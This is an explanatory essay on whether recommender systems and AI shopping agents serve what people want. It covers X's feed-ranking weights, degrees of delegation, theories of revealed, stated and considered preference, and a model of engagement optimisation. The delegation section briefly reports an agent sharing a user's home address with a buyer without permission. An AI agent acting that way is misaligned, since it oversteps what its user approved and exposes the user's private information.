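# Delegating Everyday Choices to AI: Do Recommenders and Agents Track What People Want?

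## How AI systems choose for people

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond to them. Recommender systems arrange the posts in social media feeds, the videos on the home pages of video services and the products in online shops. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a person. A recommender on a supermarket's website might suggest a brand of coffee, while an agent can choose the coffee, put it in the basket and pay. Both are forms of delegation, in which a system makes or carries out part of a choice that the person would otherwise make.

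When a household delegates the weekly groceries to one member, the arrangement works to the extent that this person knows what the others like and cares whether they get it. A recommender relies almost entirely on records of what people did, and the company that runs it decides what it should maximise.

### Gathering, predicting, ordering

Most companies don't disclose how their recommenders work. X (formerly Twitter) published much of its code in March 2023 and has released newer versions since, so outsiders know an unusual amount about its For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from strangers. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version through four stages. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. It then scores each one with models that predict how the user will respond. Filters, some before the scoring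 and some after, remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag. Finally, the software arranges the remaining posts and inserts advertisements.

The gathering stage exists because careful prediction takes a lot of computing. An online supermarket with tens of thousands of products can't practically run its best model on every product at every visit, so a faster method first cuts the range to a few hundred plausible ones. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes X's 2023 pipeline, in which a simple statistical model thinned out roughly 1,500 candidates. A large neural network then used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post to estimate the probability of each kind of response: a like, a reply, a repost or a click on the author's profile. These responses, together with viewing time and the length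 of visits, are called engagement.

A common way to predict how someone will respond to something they have never come across is collaborative filtering, which Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes as using patterns across users to recommend new items. A shop's records, for example, can form a table with a row for every shopper, a column for every product and a mark wherever that shopper has bought that product. Nearly all of the table is blank. If Ana buys oat milk, lentils and rye bread every week, and most other people who buy those things also buy tahini, the system predicts that Ana will buy it too, although it has no information about what tahini is or why anyone likes it. Larger systems compress the table by giving each shopper and each product a short list of numbers, all of the same length. Training adjusts the lists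 until multiplying a shopper's list by a product's, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a high total wherever a purchase took place. The same calculation then fills in the blanks. If Ana's list is (0.9, 0.2) and tahini's is (0.8, 0.5), the total is 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82, while for a cola with the list (0.1, 0.9) it is only 0.27.

The method cannot learn about a product that nobody has bought, because the product has no marks. X has an equivalent problem with posts that few people have seen, and deals with it by reserving some room for experiment. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough on a technical blog, X's August 2026 code can lift one such post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed, where it has a chance to collect some responses.

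### One score from many predictions

A feed needs a single order, so the separate predictions have to become one number. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each p is the predicted probability that this user will respond in a given way, and each w is the weight that X attaches to that response. In 2023 a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. In August 2026 X published new values, which cut the reply to 5 and left the like at 0.5. Take two posts, a joke and a question about local schools, and one user for whom the model has made these predictions:

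| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 10% | 1% | 0.050 + 0.135 = 0.185 | 0.050 + 0.050 = 0.100 |
| Question | 2% | 5% | 0.010 + 0.675 = 0.685 | 0.010 + 0.250 = 0.260 |

The user is five times as likely to like the joke as the question, but the question ranks higher under both sets of weights. The user is eight percentage points less likely to like the question and four points more likely to reply to it. If only likes and replies count, the question therefore ranks higher whenever a reply weighs more than twice as much as a like. A reply weighed 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and 10 times as much in August 2026.

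The full formula has many more terms, about sixty by JOPR's count. X put the August weights on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a Russian trade-press report, Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists more than a dozen of them. Copying a post's link to share it has a weight of 20, quoting the post or sending it in a private message 5 each, and following its author 4. Pressing "not interested" and reporting the post count against it, with weights of −43.2 and −234.

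The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has received, so the rumour those last figures started, that one report cancels 468 likes, is wrong. On average, a like is more than a thousand times as likely as a report. A 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, while a 0.01% chance of a report subtracts about 0.02. Negative terms can still decide the order. If our user had even a 0.5% chance of pressing "not interested" on the question about schools, its August score would fall by 0.216, to 0.044, and the joke would rank first.

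After computing the sum, X multiplies the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75. To stop one busy author from filling the feed, it also reduces the scores of that author's later posts. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%.

The weights change often. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that the company kept the 2023 formula outside the code for this very reason. By early December 2026, according to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the releases, a like had risen to 0.708 and "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. (The question would still beat the joke with any reply weight above about 1.4.)

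The list of responses that count has changed too. The 2023 formula seemed to ignore whether a user would pause over a post, which Narayanan thought was good because people cannot help staring at some things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code gives viewing time a weight of 0.004 per second, so 125 predicted seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was working on better predictions of viewing time and of whether people read a post to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) pointed out that X had not explained how much these would count relative to the existing signals.

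Li and Gao distinguish two steps in producing such a score. The system estimates the chance of a reply, which is a forecast that can be right or wrong. The platform also decides how much a reply is worth, such as ten likes, and better forecasts will not correct that judgement. Publishing code reveals only part of the judgement. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, list or setting that X had left out, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release, which their audit does not cover, filled some of these gaps by including the working weights.

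In the last step, the system learns from how users respond to the list, and their responses become data for the next round of training. Lerman describes this as a loop that runs from behaviour to data, algorithm, exposure and back to behaviour. If the supermarket puts tahini at the top of Ana's screen and she buys it, her purchase strengthens the prediction that put it there. The shop gets no such data about products it didn't show her, so its record reflects both what Ana likes and what she was shown.

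### Degrees of delegation

An ordered list is the mildest form of delegation, because the user gives up control only over which options they see first. Suppose Ana is buying groceries for the week and the supermarket's site shows her forty pasta sauces, best match first. She still compares them, picks one and pays, and she can keep scrolling or search for something else.

In theory, an accurate list of recommendations can lead a person to choose worse even when she makes the final choice herself. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, built a mathematical model of shoppers who give too much weight to whichever feature stands out, price or quality. For example, a shop stocks an excellent olive oil and a cheap one, and Ana chooses the excellent one. An AI assistant then adds a middling oil from an outside seller and correctly shows her the excellent and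 middling oils as the two best for her. Next to the middling oil, the excellent one looks too expensive for the extra quality. She switches, even though the excellent oil is still available and now has a lower price, and loses more in quality than she saves. Some shoppers in the model lose in this way, although shoppers as a group gain. The result follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed it in a real shop.

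A preselected default requires less of Ana, because she gets a result even if she does nothing. The site opens with last week's basket already filled, and that basket becomes her order unless she edits it. She can still reject the default, but doing so takes effort. Similarly, autoplay on a video service starts the next video unless the viewer stops it.

A site that makes a single recommendation shows Ana one sauce, with no others to compare it to. She still decides whether to buy it, and she can look for alternatives if she thinks of it. It is debatable whether this is more or less delegation than a default, which shows her more options but goes ahead without her.

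Some agents act only after approval. Ana types an instruction (dinners for four, no nuts, under 120 euros), and the agent fills the basket and stops before payment. She sets the terms and accepts or rejects the final order, but she never sees the alternatives the agent passed over. How meaningful her approval is depends on whether she reads the thirty lines of the order or just taps the button.

An agent that acts alone places the order every Thursday within a standing budget. Ana can still change or cancel the instruction, but she is responsible for noticing mistakes, which she will mostly do after the food has arrived. She may also be liable for them. The American bank Wells Fargo now tells customers who give an AI agent their login details that they alone are responsible for whatever the agent does, according to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026).

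Guo and colleagues divide this range into assistance, where the person still selects the product, and delegation, where the system does. This is a narrower use of "delegation" than the usual one. Amazon's Rufus, which answers questions and suggests alternatives, provides assistance. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which can fill a cart and make routine purchases, has moved towards delegation, as has Muse, an agent from Meta that researches products and buys them with the user's approval. One service can do both, so the degree of delegation depends more on the task than on the product. An agent can also do more than its user has approved. Meta says that Muse checks with users before sensitive actions such as purchases, yet one user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission.

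### Shopping agents in late 2026

People have taken up shopping agents quickly, though apparently more for looking than for buying. Meta launched Muse in September 2026 and says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up an agent within about six weeks, most commonly for shopping. DataDome, which sells protection against unwanted web traffic, reported that agents' visits to retailers' websites rose 47% on Black Friday, while human shoppers' visits rose 28%. A year earlier, Adobe measured a 693% rise in visits to American retail sites from generative AI tools, though from a small base.

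All of these numbers count accounts or visits. An agent that checks the price of a coffee machine every morning for a month produces thirty visits and perhaps no sale. Amazon's figures count the products that its Buy for Me service could buy from outside merchants, which number in the tens of millions. Surveys cited by NPR found that shoppers were growing more comfortable with agents, but that most would rather take over at payment. A May 2026 survey in *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, also found that people were content to use AI to find and compare products but wary of using it for payments and irreversible decisions.

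Some of what agents do doesn't replace a choice the person would have made. Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, gave Muse access to his inbox to clear out old emails. It flagged that shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale and suggested asking the shop to refund the difference. The shop refused, Muse supplied wording for a second request, and Lindsey got back $54.11. He told NPR that he "never would have thought of it".

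### Three questions about the basket

Ana might ask whether the system that chose her groceries was designed for the right goal. A supermarket could design its software to increase the size of her orders, bring her back more often or choose meals she enjoys, and these goals can lead to different choices. "What Ana wants" can also mean different things, because what she grabs when tired can differ from what she would say in a survey or choose after thinking it over.

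A system that aims to give a shopper what she wants can still misjudge her. If she once bought peanuts for a guest, a model that learns from purchases may keep recommending them.

A shopper who lets an AI agent order her groceries may or may not be better off for not having chosen them herself. She may save an hour and a good deal of dithering over pasta sauce. She may also end up with a kitchen full of food that suits her well enough but that she would not have picked, and with less practice at choosing.

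## What it means to want something

We could use at least four standards to judge whether a recommender gives people what they want. A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person does. A stated preference is one the person reports when asked. A considered preference is what the person would want after informed reflection, even if they have never said so or acted on it. Welfare is how well the person's life goes for them, and many philosophers think that what is good for a person can differ from anything that person wants.

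Often the four agree. If a man buys coffee every week, says he likes it, would still want it after reading up on it and is better off for drinking it, his shopping agent has an easy job. Other cases are harder. Marek tells his video service that he wants documentaries, and then watches crime shows most evenings. Ana is on a diet, and when she is tired she adds crisps to her grocery order. Lena has bought the same white loaf for years and has never given bread a thought. A system that chose for them would choose differently under each standard:

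| Standard | Marek's evening | Ana's crisps | Lena's bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | A crime show | Crisps | The usual white loaf |
| Stated preference | A documentary | No crisps | Whatever she answers when asked |
| Considered preference | Whichever he would stand by after thinking about it | Probably no crisps, unless reflection turns her against the diet | Perhaps nothing definite |
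| Welfare | Whichever does him more good, possibly the one that lets him rest | Depends on her health, her enjoyment and how hard the diet is on her | Depends on her health and tastes, even if she never thinks about them |

### What choices reveal

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson complained that other economists claimed to have given up utility, roughly a quantity of satisfaction, while their work still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from purchases instead because, as the encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference* explains, an observer can see what a shopper buys but not what she prefers.

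If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she bought. The weak axiom of revealed preference is a test of whether such purchases are consistent. Suppose she buys basket x at prices p and a different basket y at prices q, and write p·x for what basket x costs at prices p. The axiom is:

if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y

If Ana could have afforded basket y when she bought basket x, then x must have been too expensive for her when she bought y. For example, one might be a fruit basket of six apples and two bags of crisps, and the other a snack basket of two apples and four bags of crisps. We assume that Ana spends her whole budget each week.

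| Week | Apple | Bag of crisps | Fruit basket | Snack basket | Ana buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €1 | €1 | €8 | €6 | Fruit |
| Week 2, if apples go up | €3 | €1 | €20 | €10 | Snack |
| Week 2, if crisps go up | €1 | €3 | €12 | €14 | Snack |

In week 1 Ana buys the fruit basket although the snack basket is cheaper. If apples then triple in price and she switches to the snack basket, she is still consistent, because the fruit basket now costs €20 and she has €10 to spend. If crisps triple in price instead and she switches, she breaks the axiom, because she pays €14 for the snack basket when she could have had the fruit basket for €12.

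A stricter condition, the strong axiom, covers chains of purchases. If Ana's choices rank one basket above a second and the second above a third, they must not rank the third above the first. A shopper who meets this condition behaves as if she had a single ranking of all baskets and always bought the highest-ranked one she could afford.

The words "as if" matter, because the ranking summarises her purchases and need not exist in her head. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2006), imagine that drug addicts turn out to satisfy the strong axiom. They ask whether anyone could conclude from this that addicts' brains have no separate functions pulling in different directions. Plainly nobody could. (The separation has limits. Econlib also points out that when economists build assumptions about people's beliefs into their models, psychologists can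 test those assumptions and find them false.)

The axiom therefore doesn't test whether Ana enjoys her crisps or regrets them. If she buys them every Tuesday night at any price she can afford, her purchases can be consistent. She breaks the axiom if she orders fruit on Sunday morning and snacks on Tuesday night when both baskets are the same price. An economist can remove the inconsistency by treating crisps on a tired evening as a different product from crisps on a Sunday, and they may really be different to her. But if the economist does this whenever purchases conflict, no shopper will ever count as inconsistent.

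Companies that run recommenders usually rely on a looser version of Samuelson's idea. His axiom compares a purchase with everything else the shopper could have afforded. Marek chose from the few rows of programmes his service showed him, so his viewing reveals at most that he preferred a crime show to the other programmes he noticed and perhaps to going to bed.

The main objection to using behaviour as a guide to what people want is that behaviour includes lapses. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, note that people give in to temptation, settle for the first acceptable option when they have too much to think about, and keep up habits after better alternatives appear. A system that ranks options by past behaviour reproduces these lapses, and may strengthen them by recommending more of the same.

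A defender can reply that the designer should look at more behaviour. Ana may also pay for a diet app, or ask the supermarket to hide its snacks from her. If Marek cancels after the service offers him only crime shows for two months, that is also a choice, and a more deliberate one than letting the next episode start. This is a good reply, but the designer now has a record of Ana both buying crisps and asking the shop to hide them. The axiom exposes this conflict but gives no reason to favour either choice. To rank the request above the purchase, the designer has to add a judgement, for instance that Ana was thinking clearly when she made the request.

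### What people say

Asking Ana and Marek what they want would tell the system directly about the diet and the documentaries. But people give up nothing by answering, and some answers are polite or aspirational. Marek may tell a survey that he likes documentaries because it is the respectable answer or because he would like it to be true.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid such answers. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Each participant first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. The posts came from high- and low-quality sources, from established newspapers and fact-checkers to conspiracy pages. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according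 to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. Giving a coin to one post left fewer for the others, so participants couldn't simply approve of everything.

The researchers counted a gap when someone had engaged with low-quality news but given it no more than one coin. They invited only people with a gap to an hour-long video interview, and analysed twenty of the interviews, ten with women and ten with men. Participants designed a feed for somebody else, because Kim and colleagues hoped that people would speak more openly if nobody was judging their own tastes. They picked one of three invented users (a 24-year-old liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old and a 21-year-old conservative) and described that user's ideal feed. Then they ranked posts from a set of fifteen and removed the ones that didn't belong. Finally, they compared their ranking with one that ordered the same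 posts by their original engagement on Facebook.

In the one-minute feed, participants did not engage significantly more with high-quality sources than with low-quality ones, but they gave the high-quality sources significantly more coins. The feeds they built had less in common with the engagement ranking than random feeds did, so participants were pushing down some of the content that had drawn the most reactions. Their feeds put more reliable sources at the top and mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying. Eleven of the twenty named accuracy or trustworthiness among the values that guided them, and only five named entertainment.

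Four participants ended up with something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, because they approached the task as a company would and tried to hold users' attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know American news sources well enough to tell which to trust.

Some of the contrast between reactions and coins comes from how the researchers chose their participants, since they interviewed only people who had engaged with low-quality news and given it almost no coins. By the paper's figures, 34 of the 38 people who passed the other entry checks showed a gap, but the two tasks differed in more than one way. Participants reacted to the posts with a timer running and gave out the coins without one, so haste may explain part of the gap. The mock feeds were also not personalised, and Kim and colleagues make no claim about users outside this age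 group.

Participants who design a feed for an invented user may also choose what they think that person ought to read, especially if the user is 18. Kim and colleagues concede that this approach may have taken the answers further from how people judge their own feeds. However, participants' coins, which concerned their own ideal feeds, matched the feeds they built for the invented users better than they matched the engagement ranking. This suggests that people's stated views are fairly stable across the two tasks, though it doesn't show that they would be glad of such a feed in everyday use.

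A more direct reply to the complaint about aspirational answers is that an aspiration is something a person wants. If Marek really would like to be someone who watches documentaries, a service that ignores that wish has missed a fact about him. But a survey answer alone doesn't show whether a person seriously wishes for something or is just being polite.

### Wanting to want

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order from second-order desires in his 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat crisps. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. When someone wants a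 particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

Frankfurt compares two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on some other desire, while the other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view on which desire he should act on. Levine gives a milder example in the blog post *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, of someone who wants a chocolate chip cookie and wishes they didn't. Ana is in the same position with her crisps.

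Frankfurt's view also distinguishes between two versions of Marek who watch the same programmes and give the same survey answers. One wishes documentaries moved him the way crime shows do, so his answer expresses a second-order volition. The other is happy with crime shows and says "documentaries" to be polite.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, his 2004 Stanford lectures, Frankfurt (2005) went further, arguing that a desire does not in itself give a person a reason to satisfy it, though many philosophers think it gives at least a weak one. He writes that "what it gives him is a problem", namely whether to accept the desire as his own or disown it. He imagines a father who feels a sudden, inexplicable urge to kill a son he loves. Frankfurt argues that the father has no reason at all to kill him, and that it would be absurd to say he has a weak reason that his love outweighs.

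If Ana has disowned her craving in this way, a grocery agent should give her late-night crisp purchases no weight at all. X's formula, by contrast, counts a predicted response whether or not the user endorses the desire behind it. Still, few people disown a craving for crisps the way they would disown an urge to murder. Ana may just want crisps less than she wants to lose weight, in which case an occasional bag is part of what she wants.

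Lena's indifference to bread does not make her a wanton. Frankfurt thinks that people usually accept their desires without noticing that they do. He also distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. A man may want to flick away a crumb, and do so willingly, but not mind if the desire disappeared. Many of the desires behind a weekly grocery order are probably like this, and an agent that swaps one brand of kitchen roll for another goes against nothing its user cares about. Things can also matter to people who have never considered them. In Frankfurt's example, vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health. The fibre in Lena's bread may be important to her in the same way if she cares about her health.

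The Pomona College notes raise two difficulties. The first is that people can have desires about their second-order desires, and desires about those, so it is unclear why anyone should stop at the second level. The second is that the higher desire is not always the more genuine one. Marek might be ashamed of crime shows only because his parents sneered at television. Frankfurt's lectures give a reasonable answer to the first difficulty. A person is wholehearted when nothing at any higher level conflicts with the desire that moves them, and then there is no need to consider further levels. On the second, he holds that how a person came to have an attitude doesn't matter, only whether they now identify with it. This is harder to accept when the attitude is Marek's inherited shame, and harder still when it is a taste that a recommender helped create.

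### Wanting with the facts in hand

People can also wholeheartedly endorse a desire that rests on a mistake. Frankfurt mentions in a footnote that his view could be extended to what people would care about if they were properly acquainted with it, but he doesn't develop the idea. The philosopher Peter Railton had already built an account around it in *Moral Realism* (1986). He compares a person, A, with A+, who is the same person with complete knowledge of their own body, mind, history and circumstances, and who makes no errors of reasoning. A+ then considers what they would want themselves to want if they were back in A's situation.

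Railton brings in A's situation because A and A+ can need different things. A+ knows everything and so would not want more information for A+, but A might badly need some.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a tall glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't object to having this desire, so it would pass Frankfurt's test. But he is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even allowing for how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. Lonnie resembles the two participants in the news study who wanted reliable sources but couldn't recognise them. Better information would have changed which posts they picked, but they would still have wanted reliable sources.

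The account can also produce an answer for Lena, who has no view on bread but could have one if she were informed. For Marek, the answer depends on facts he may not know, such as how he tends to feel the morning after each kind of evening.

The most serious objection is that informed reflection may have no single result. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in gambling experiments, published from 1971 on, that people's preferences can depend on how someone asks about them. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of €10 and another a 10% chance of €90, so both are worth €9 on average. Many people pick the safer bet when choosing between them, but many of the same people set a higher minimum price for selling the riskier one. One explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to the size of the prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a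 preference when they need one, rather than recalling one they already have.

If that is also true of bread, what Lena would want after reflection may depend on whether she first reads about fibre, price or flavour. This would be a problem for Railton, who infers the desires of A+ from the way people's desires change as they learn one thing after another. His method works only if the order in which they learn makes no difference, which he himself calls "a big 'if'". An informed person who noticed that they had ranked two bets in opposite ways would presumably want to fix the conflict, but they would not know from the conflict alone which ranking to give up.

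Railton has partial replies. He accepts that measuring preferences, or even reflecting on them, can disturb them, and that measuring tends to, but he takes this as a reason to be careful, not to doubt that people have interests. If A+ would find several options equally good, then they are equally good for A. The objection also applies to some preferences more than others. A woman with a nut allergy doesn't construct her wish to avoid nuts when the supermarket asks about it, and a result about unfamiliar bets is no evidence that she does. In the news study, which is closer to everyday choices, one participant remarked that many users "don't have a strong preference", and another thought people might feel liberal on some days and not on others. When a preference is that unsettled, an agent can offer a few sensible options and let the person form a preference without claiming to have found one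 already there.

Other critics doubt that information can settle what people want for its own sake. Lonnie wants to feel better, and knowing the facts only helps him choose better means. Someone may know all the facts and still be torn between a quiet life and an adventurous one. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's analysis cannot easily meet all its aims, one of which is to base a person's good on natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion.

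### What is good for a person

Railton was offering a theory of welfare. On his view, a person's considered preferences match what is good for them because the same facts explain both. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and his situation, and those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Other philosophers define welfare without reference to desire. Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, while objective-list theorists count things such as friendship, health and knowledge whether or not the person wants them. A hedonist might prescribe crime shows for Marek, while an objective-list theorist might prescribe documentaries.

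Uğurel and Yabe turn welfare into something a recommender could estimate. They consider suggestions for places to go, and write the value to a person of an outing as

U = V − C + ε

where V is the benefit of the activity, C the cost of getting there in time and money, and ε a random term for everything else. Suppose a fashionable restaurant across town is worth 8 to Lena and the trip costs her 6, while a café round the corner is worth 5 and costs her 1. Leaving out the random term, the restaurant comes to 2 and the café to 4. A system that looks only at how much she would enjoy the meal sends her across town.

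They propose two tests for a recommendation. Under the first, the system recommends an outing only if the probability that U is at least zero exceeds some threshold, such as 80%. Under the second, it estimates regret, which is how much better the best available option is than the recommended one, and recommends only if the expected regret is small. The restaurant may well pass the first test, because Lena would probably be glad she went. But its regret is 4 − 2 = 2, so it fails the second test if the tolerance is 1. If nothing passes, the system can suggest something safer or make no suggestion. Marek's service could do a similar calculation with lost sleep in place of traffic.

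The formula corrects for downsides that people overlook, but it still relies on preferences more than the word "welfare" suggests. Uğurel and Yabe calculate V as the match between an activity's features and the person's tastes. If Ana likes crisps, crisps score well unless someone decides how much they harm her diet and adds that to the calculation.

That decision could be criticized as paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good. Ana is an adult, and what she eats is hers to decide. If a supermarket stops selling her crisps because it has concluded that she would be better off without them, she has grounds to complain even if the supermarket is right.

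Those who favour a welfare standard can answer that an estimate of what is good for a person should include her own tastes. Railton warns against assuming that what is good for people must be what others find admirable, since some people may need "not-very-appetizing things" to flourish. Defenders of the standard can also distinguish the estimate from what a system does with it. Ana can still buy the crisps if a system puts them on the second page or reminds her of her diet. An agent that places the order without consulting her and leaves them out comes closer to refusing her, because she may never learn that it made a choice. And a company cannot avoid paternalism just by ranking products by sales, because it still decides what customers see first, without even claiming that this is good for them.

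These answers support welfare as an aim more strongly than they support any particular company's judgement of it. Railton's A+ knows everything about A and has no interests of their own, whereas a supermarket has a record of Ana's purchases and makes a profit on crisps. When the supermarket's estimate of what is good for Ana conflicts with an instruction she gave after thinking about it, the supermarket has strong reason to follow the instruction, which she can change herself if it turns out to be wrong.

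## Inferring wants from behaviour

A supermarket that profits from crisps has a reason to misread Ana, but a company can also misread users it is trying to please. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of crisps almost without noticing, and the host, who wants the guest to have a good time, refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and the host cannot tell which from the empty bowl.

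Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of this mistake for services that show people one item after another. They left out advertising and profit. The platform aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay, so it offers whatever keeps them longest.

### Two systems in one viewer

The model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 2 is reflective and compares staying with the other things the person could be doing. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the person goes on to the next one without really deciding to. If it doesn't, system 2 chooses whether to stay or leave.

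Suppose Marek's video service plays short crime episodes. Four numbers describe his evening:

| Symbol | Meaning | Marek's value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of an episode to him while he still wants to watch | 1.5 |
| W | Value of what he could do in the same time instead, such as sleep | 1 |
| q | Probability, after each episode, that he still wants another | 0.9 |
| p | Probability that an episode hooks system 1, so that he watches the next one regardless | Varies |

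Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, a British word for the quality of food that is hard to stop eating.

Marek's session has two phases. In the first he still wants to watch. He watches one episode for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of episodes is

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q)

In each episode he gains v but gives up the W he could have had elsewhere, so the first phase is worth (v−W)/(1−q). With q = 0.9 and v−W = 0.5, that is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

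The second phase begins when he has had enough. Further episodes are now worth nothing to him, but he can leave only if the last one didn't hook him. He watches one unwanted episode with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1−p) episodes. Each of them costs him W. Putting the phases together:

Expected utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

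Before Marek opens the app, his system 2 predicts the whole session, including the part it won't control. If the expected utility is negative, he stays away, and his utility and session length are both zero. If he starts, he has no reason to leave during the first phase, because as long as he wants another episode, his prospects are the same as when he started.

The service can now try out different content:

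| Content | p | q | Expected episodes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hooks him | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Often hooks him | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Hooks him as often as he will put up with | 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Hooks him more often still | Above 5/6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Never hooks him, but holds his interest longer | 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 7 |

If the service makes its episodes steadily more moreish, sessions grow from 10 episodes to 14 and then 15, and every test looks like a success until Marek quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are always longest at the point where the user gets nothing out of them. While Marek still gains something from his evenings, the service can lengthen them by making the episodes slightly more moreish. The model could therefore explain why the people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are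 often the heaviest users.

In the second and last rows of the table, Marek watches 14 episodes on average, but his utility is seven times as high in the last row. A company that looks only at average session length cannot tell these cases apart. The full record of session lengths would help here, since individual sessions vary more in the last row, but it would not always be enough. The formula for length is symmetric in p and q, so swapping their values leaves the probability of every possible length unchanged. The swap can still change Marek's utility. If episodes are worth 3 each, his utility is 20 − 4 = 16 when q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, but 10 − 9 = 1 when q = 0.8 and p = 0.9.

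A moreish episode may also be a better one, so moreish content isn't necessarily bad. If v rises with p, for example as 1.5 + 0.4p, Marek's utility climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, where he watches 11 episodes. It falls to 4.2 at p = 0.8 and reaches zero near p = 0.9, where he watches between 18 and 19. Longer sessions therefore indicate higher utility only up to 11 episodes, and lower utility beyond that.

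Session length can also mislead when system 1 plays no part. A series of instructional videos can take a whole evening to explain what a short one would have covered. If q rises from 0.9 to 0.95 while v drops from 1.5 to 1.2, the session doubles to 20 videos and utility falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever maximising engagement lowers the user's utility, the content that maximises engagement must be either more moreish than the content that is best for the user, or longer-lasting but less valuable.

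If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, optimizing for engagement does little harm. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v stays within 0.01 of 1.5 and the best possible session lasts 10 items, then by their theorem the loss is at most about 0.28, out of a utility of roughly 5. They compare such content to salad.

### Is system 2 the real Marek?

The proofs assume that items are drawn independently from a fixed pool, so the appeal of one episode doesn't help predict the appeal of the next. Cliffhangers break this assumption, as does a feed that adjusts while someone scrolls. Kleinberg and colleagues also analysed a version in which interest fades gradually instead of ending suddenly, and the modelled users behaved in much the same way.

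A more debatable assumption is that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences. The model sets the value of the second phase of Marek's evening at zero because system 2 has lost interest, but he may still be enjoying himself. If the four extra episodes at p = 0.8 are worth 0.75 each to him, each lowers the evening's value by 0.25 instead of 1, and the evening is worth 4 instead of 1. If they are worth more than 1 each, the longer session is better, and his plan to stop after ten was too strict.

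Some plans are too strict. Marek's reflective preferences may include a contempt for television that he picked up from his parents, and a tired person who keeps watching may be resting, even if they would be embarrassed to schedule it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the model's three creators and the economist Jens Ludwig, concedes that nobody can hope to measure people's true preferences. It also notes that in familiar and predictable situations, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes much better.

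However, people who overrun often say afterwards that they wish they hadn't, and it would be odd to ignore this. The assumption therefore seems more reasonable for someone who regrets most of their long evenings than for someone who only feels they should regret them.

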